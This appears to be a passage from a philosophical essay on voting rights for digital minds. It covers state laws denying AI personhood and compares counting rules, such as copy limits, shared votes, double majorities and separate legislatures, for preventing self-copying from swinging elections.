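Several American states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah's Legal Personhood Amendments of 2024 forbid government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property, managing companies or marrying.

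In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating an "electronic person" status for the most sophisticated robots, but by 2020 it was stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, though this was more publicity than constitutional reform.

A digital mind could become a legal person and still have no vote, so laws against AI personhood matter less to voting than they may seem to. Legal personhood is mainly the ability to hold legal rights and duties, such as the right to own property or go to court. New Zealand has given it to a river, and companies have it almost everywhere but do not normally vote in public elections.

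These laws also cannot show that digital minds lack a claim to vote. Suppose a country gave the vote to everyone subject to its laws, but counted only legal persons as subject to them. Its legislature could exclude any group by refusing to recognise its members as persons, and that group would have no vote with which to object. Likewise, an Ohio law declaring AI systems non-sentient would not make them non-sentient.

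### When voters can copy themselves

Suppose a polity has given a vote to everyone who qualifies, which includes 1,000 humans and 200 digital minds. Among the humans, 600 favour rule A and 400 favour rule B. The digital minds all favour B, so the vote is tied at 600 each. If one digital mind copies itself overnight and the copy also votes, B wins by 601 to 600, although nobody has changed their mind.

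Copying could also make persuasion pointless. If supporters of A spent a year winning over fifty humans, they would lead by 650 to 550. Their opponents could then win by making 101 copies, which might take an afternoon.

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would otherwise give a huge digital majority control of everything, including welfare payments and property law. They suggest testing any remedy by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. If humans could duplicate themselves, they would probably change their constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones".

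The table shows how four remedies would work in this example. The group votes assume that the 200 digital minds are copies of four originals.

| Counting rule | Result | Effect of one more copy |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | Tie, 600 to 600 | B wins, 601 to 600 |
| One vote each, with a ban on new copies | Tie, 600 to 600 | The copy would be illegal |
| One vote per group of copies | A wins, 600 to 404 | None |
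| Majorities required among both humans and digital minds | Deadlock | None |
| Separate legislatures | A for humans, B for digital minds | None |

### Limits on copying

A limit on copying changes Waldron's argument less than the other remedies do, because it restricts the reproduction of digital minds and leaves every existing member with one vote of equal weight.

A complete ban would be unfair over time, because humans would keep having children and the digital share of the electorate would shrink. The polity could instead let both groups grow at the same rate. If each grew by 1% and the new members of each group voted in the same proportions as the existing ones, A would gain six human votes, and B would gain four human votes and two digital ones. The vote would still be tied, at 606 each.

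To enforce the limit, the government would have to know what was running on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman think such monitoring will be necessary anyway, to stop people from abusing digital minds in secret. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memory of everything else. The inspector's code could be public, so that anyone could check what it did.

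The hardest case is a copy that somebody makes illegally. It may have a good sense of justice, and it did not choose to break the law. One of Bostrom and Shulman's principles is that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. But they allow that the law might restrict the political power of illegal copies, because otherwise people would have a reason to make more of them. Such a restriction would punish the copy for what its maker did, which is difficult to reconcile with the equal respect that Waldron's fourth premise requires.

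A gentler rule would make every new mind, legal or not, wait eighteen years for its vote, as humans commonly do. The law would have to count calendar years, because a mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human would live through eighteen years of its own time in less than a week. Eighteen calendar years would be a very long wait for such a mind, but a shorter wait could still deter anyone from making voters for the next election. A waiting period would also fit Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's view that the moral powers have to last.

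### One vote for each group of copies

If the 200 digital minds descend from four originals, they could have four votes between them. Rule A would then win by 600 to 404, and further copying would make no difference. Shulman and Bostrom similarly suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. In a group of fifty, each member would have a fiftieth of a vote.

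Whether this is fair depends on how separate the copies are. Bostrom and Shulman note that several copies of one AI could resemble each other more than a human resembles her younger self, and might therefore share rights and responsibilities. If fifty copies share every memory and somebody keeps their opinions synchronised, they have formed only one opinion between them, and giving them fifty votes would break Waldron's fifth premise. Giving them one vote would also break it if they have spent years in different jobs and think for themselves, because their separate opinions would be counted as one.

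Agreement alone is not a good reason to count several voters as one. Identical twins get a vote each, and so do a thousand party members who always vote the same way, because each of them could have reached a different conclusion. Bostrom and Shulman believe two runs of the same conscious program contain twice the experience of one, so copies might count separately when a polity considers their suffering, even if they share a vote.

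There is also no obvious place to start counting. If the four originals were versions of a single earlier model, B would have 401 votes rather than 404. Humans also have common ancestors, but nobody proposes giving each family only one vote.

Shared votes would give people a new reason to copy their opponents. Suppose a majority within each group decides how to cast the group's vote. A supporter of A could steal a digital mind from a group of fifty, alter it to prefer A and make 51 copies. The copies would outvote the original fifty and take over the group's vote. A polity with shared votes would therefore still have to control copying.

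### Majorities on both sides

Another option is to require every law to win a majority among humans and a separate majority among digital minds. In this example, neither A nor B passes, because humans support A by 600 to 400 and digital minds support B by 200 to none.

Neither side can then impose its will on the other, which would reassure whichever side feared the other's numbers. But Waldron's argument begins from the need for a common decision, and this rule fails to produce one when the two sides disagree. If a law is already in force, deadlock favours the members who like it. The rule also gives votes unequal weight, because 101 digital minds can block a law that all 1,000 humans want, but it takes at least 500 humans to block a law.

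The Northern Ireland Assembly uses a softer rule for some decisions. A proposal can pass with 60% of all votes if at least 40% of unionists and 40% of nationalists support it. If humans and digital minds adopted this rule, B would have exactly the 40% of human votes it needed, but only half of all votes. The digital minds could then create 300 copies, which would give B 900 of 1,500 votes, or 60%. A rule soft enough to avoid deadlock may therefore again let digital minds change the result by copying themselves.

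Copying could also decide which side controlled the digital vote. If 110 digital minds favoured B and 90 favoured A, A's supporters could make 21 copies of themselves and win by 111 to 110. Dividing the electorate in two prevents digital minds from using copies to outvote humans, but a digital faction could still use them to outvote other digital minds.

### Separate legislatures

Humans and digital minds could instead each make their own laws on matters that concern only themselves. The human legislature would adopt A by 600 to 400 for contracts between humans, and the digital legislature would adopt B unanimously for contracts between digital minds. This is consistent with Waldron's first premise, since people who do not need a common rule have no reason to vote on one together.

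Separate legislatures would not help with contracts between a human and a digital mind, which were the reason for needing a common rule. They would also disadvantage the 400 humans who favour B. Half of the whole polity shares their view, but they would be a permanent minority in the human legislature.

David Miller, in Bowman's collection, divides the problem of democratic boundaries into three questions: who may take part in a decision, where and to whom it applies, and which matters the body may decide. Separate legislatures answer the first question by dividing the voters, but the two sides would still have to answer the others together. Digital minds might say that pausing one of them is their own affair, while a human who owned the computer might call it a question of human property. As with a treaty, a joint body would have to settle such questions, and the two sides would again have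 to argue about how many votes each should have on it.

### Choosing a counting rule

Limits on copying, with a waiting period for new voters, fit Waldron's premises better than the alternatives because they keep everyone's vote equal. Shared votes make sense as an addition, but only for copies that have not yet begun to think independently. Separate legislatures are useful where no common rule is needed, and double majorities might be worth the risk of deadlock for irreversible decisions, such as erasing every copy of a mind.

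The members would still have to choose among these rules, and the result could depend on which rule they used to make that choice. Suppose everyone who favours A wants shared votes and everyone who favours B wants one vote each. If the members decide by one vote each, the two sides tie at 600. If they decide by shared votes, the side that wants shared votes wins by 600 to 404. The two sides would find it easier to agree on a rule before either had made copies and before they knew which of them copying would help.
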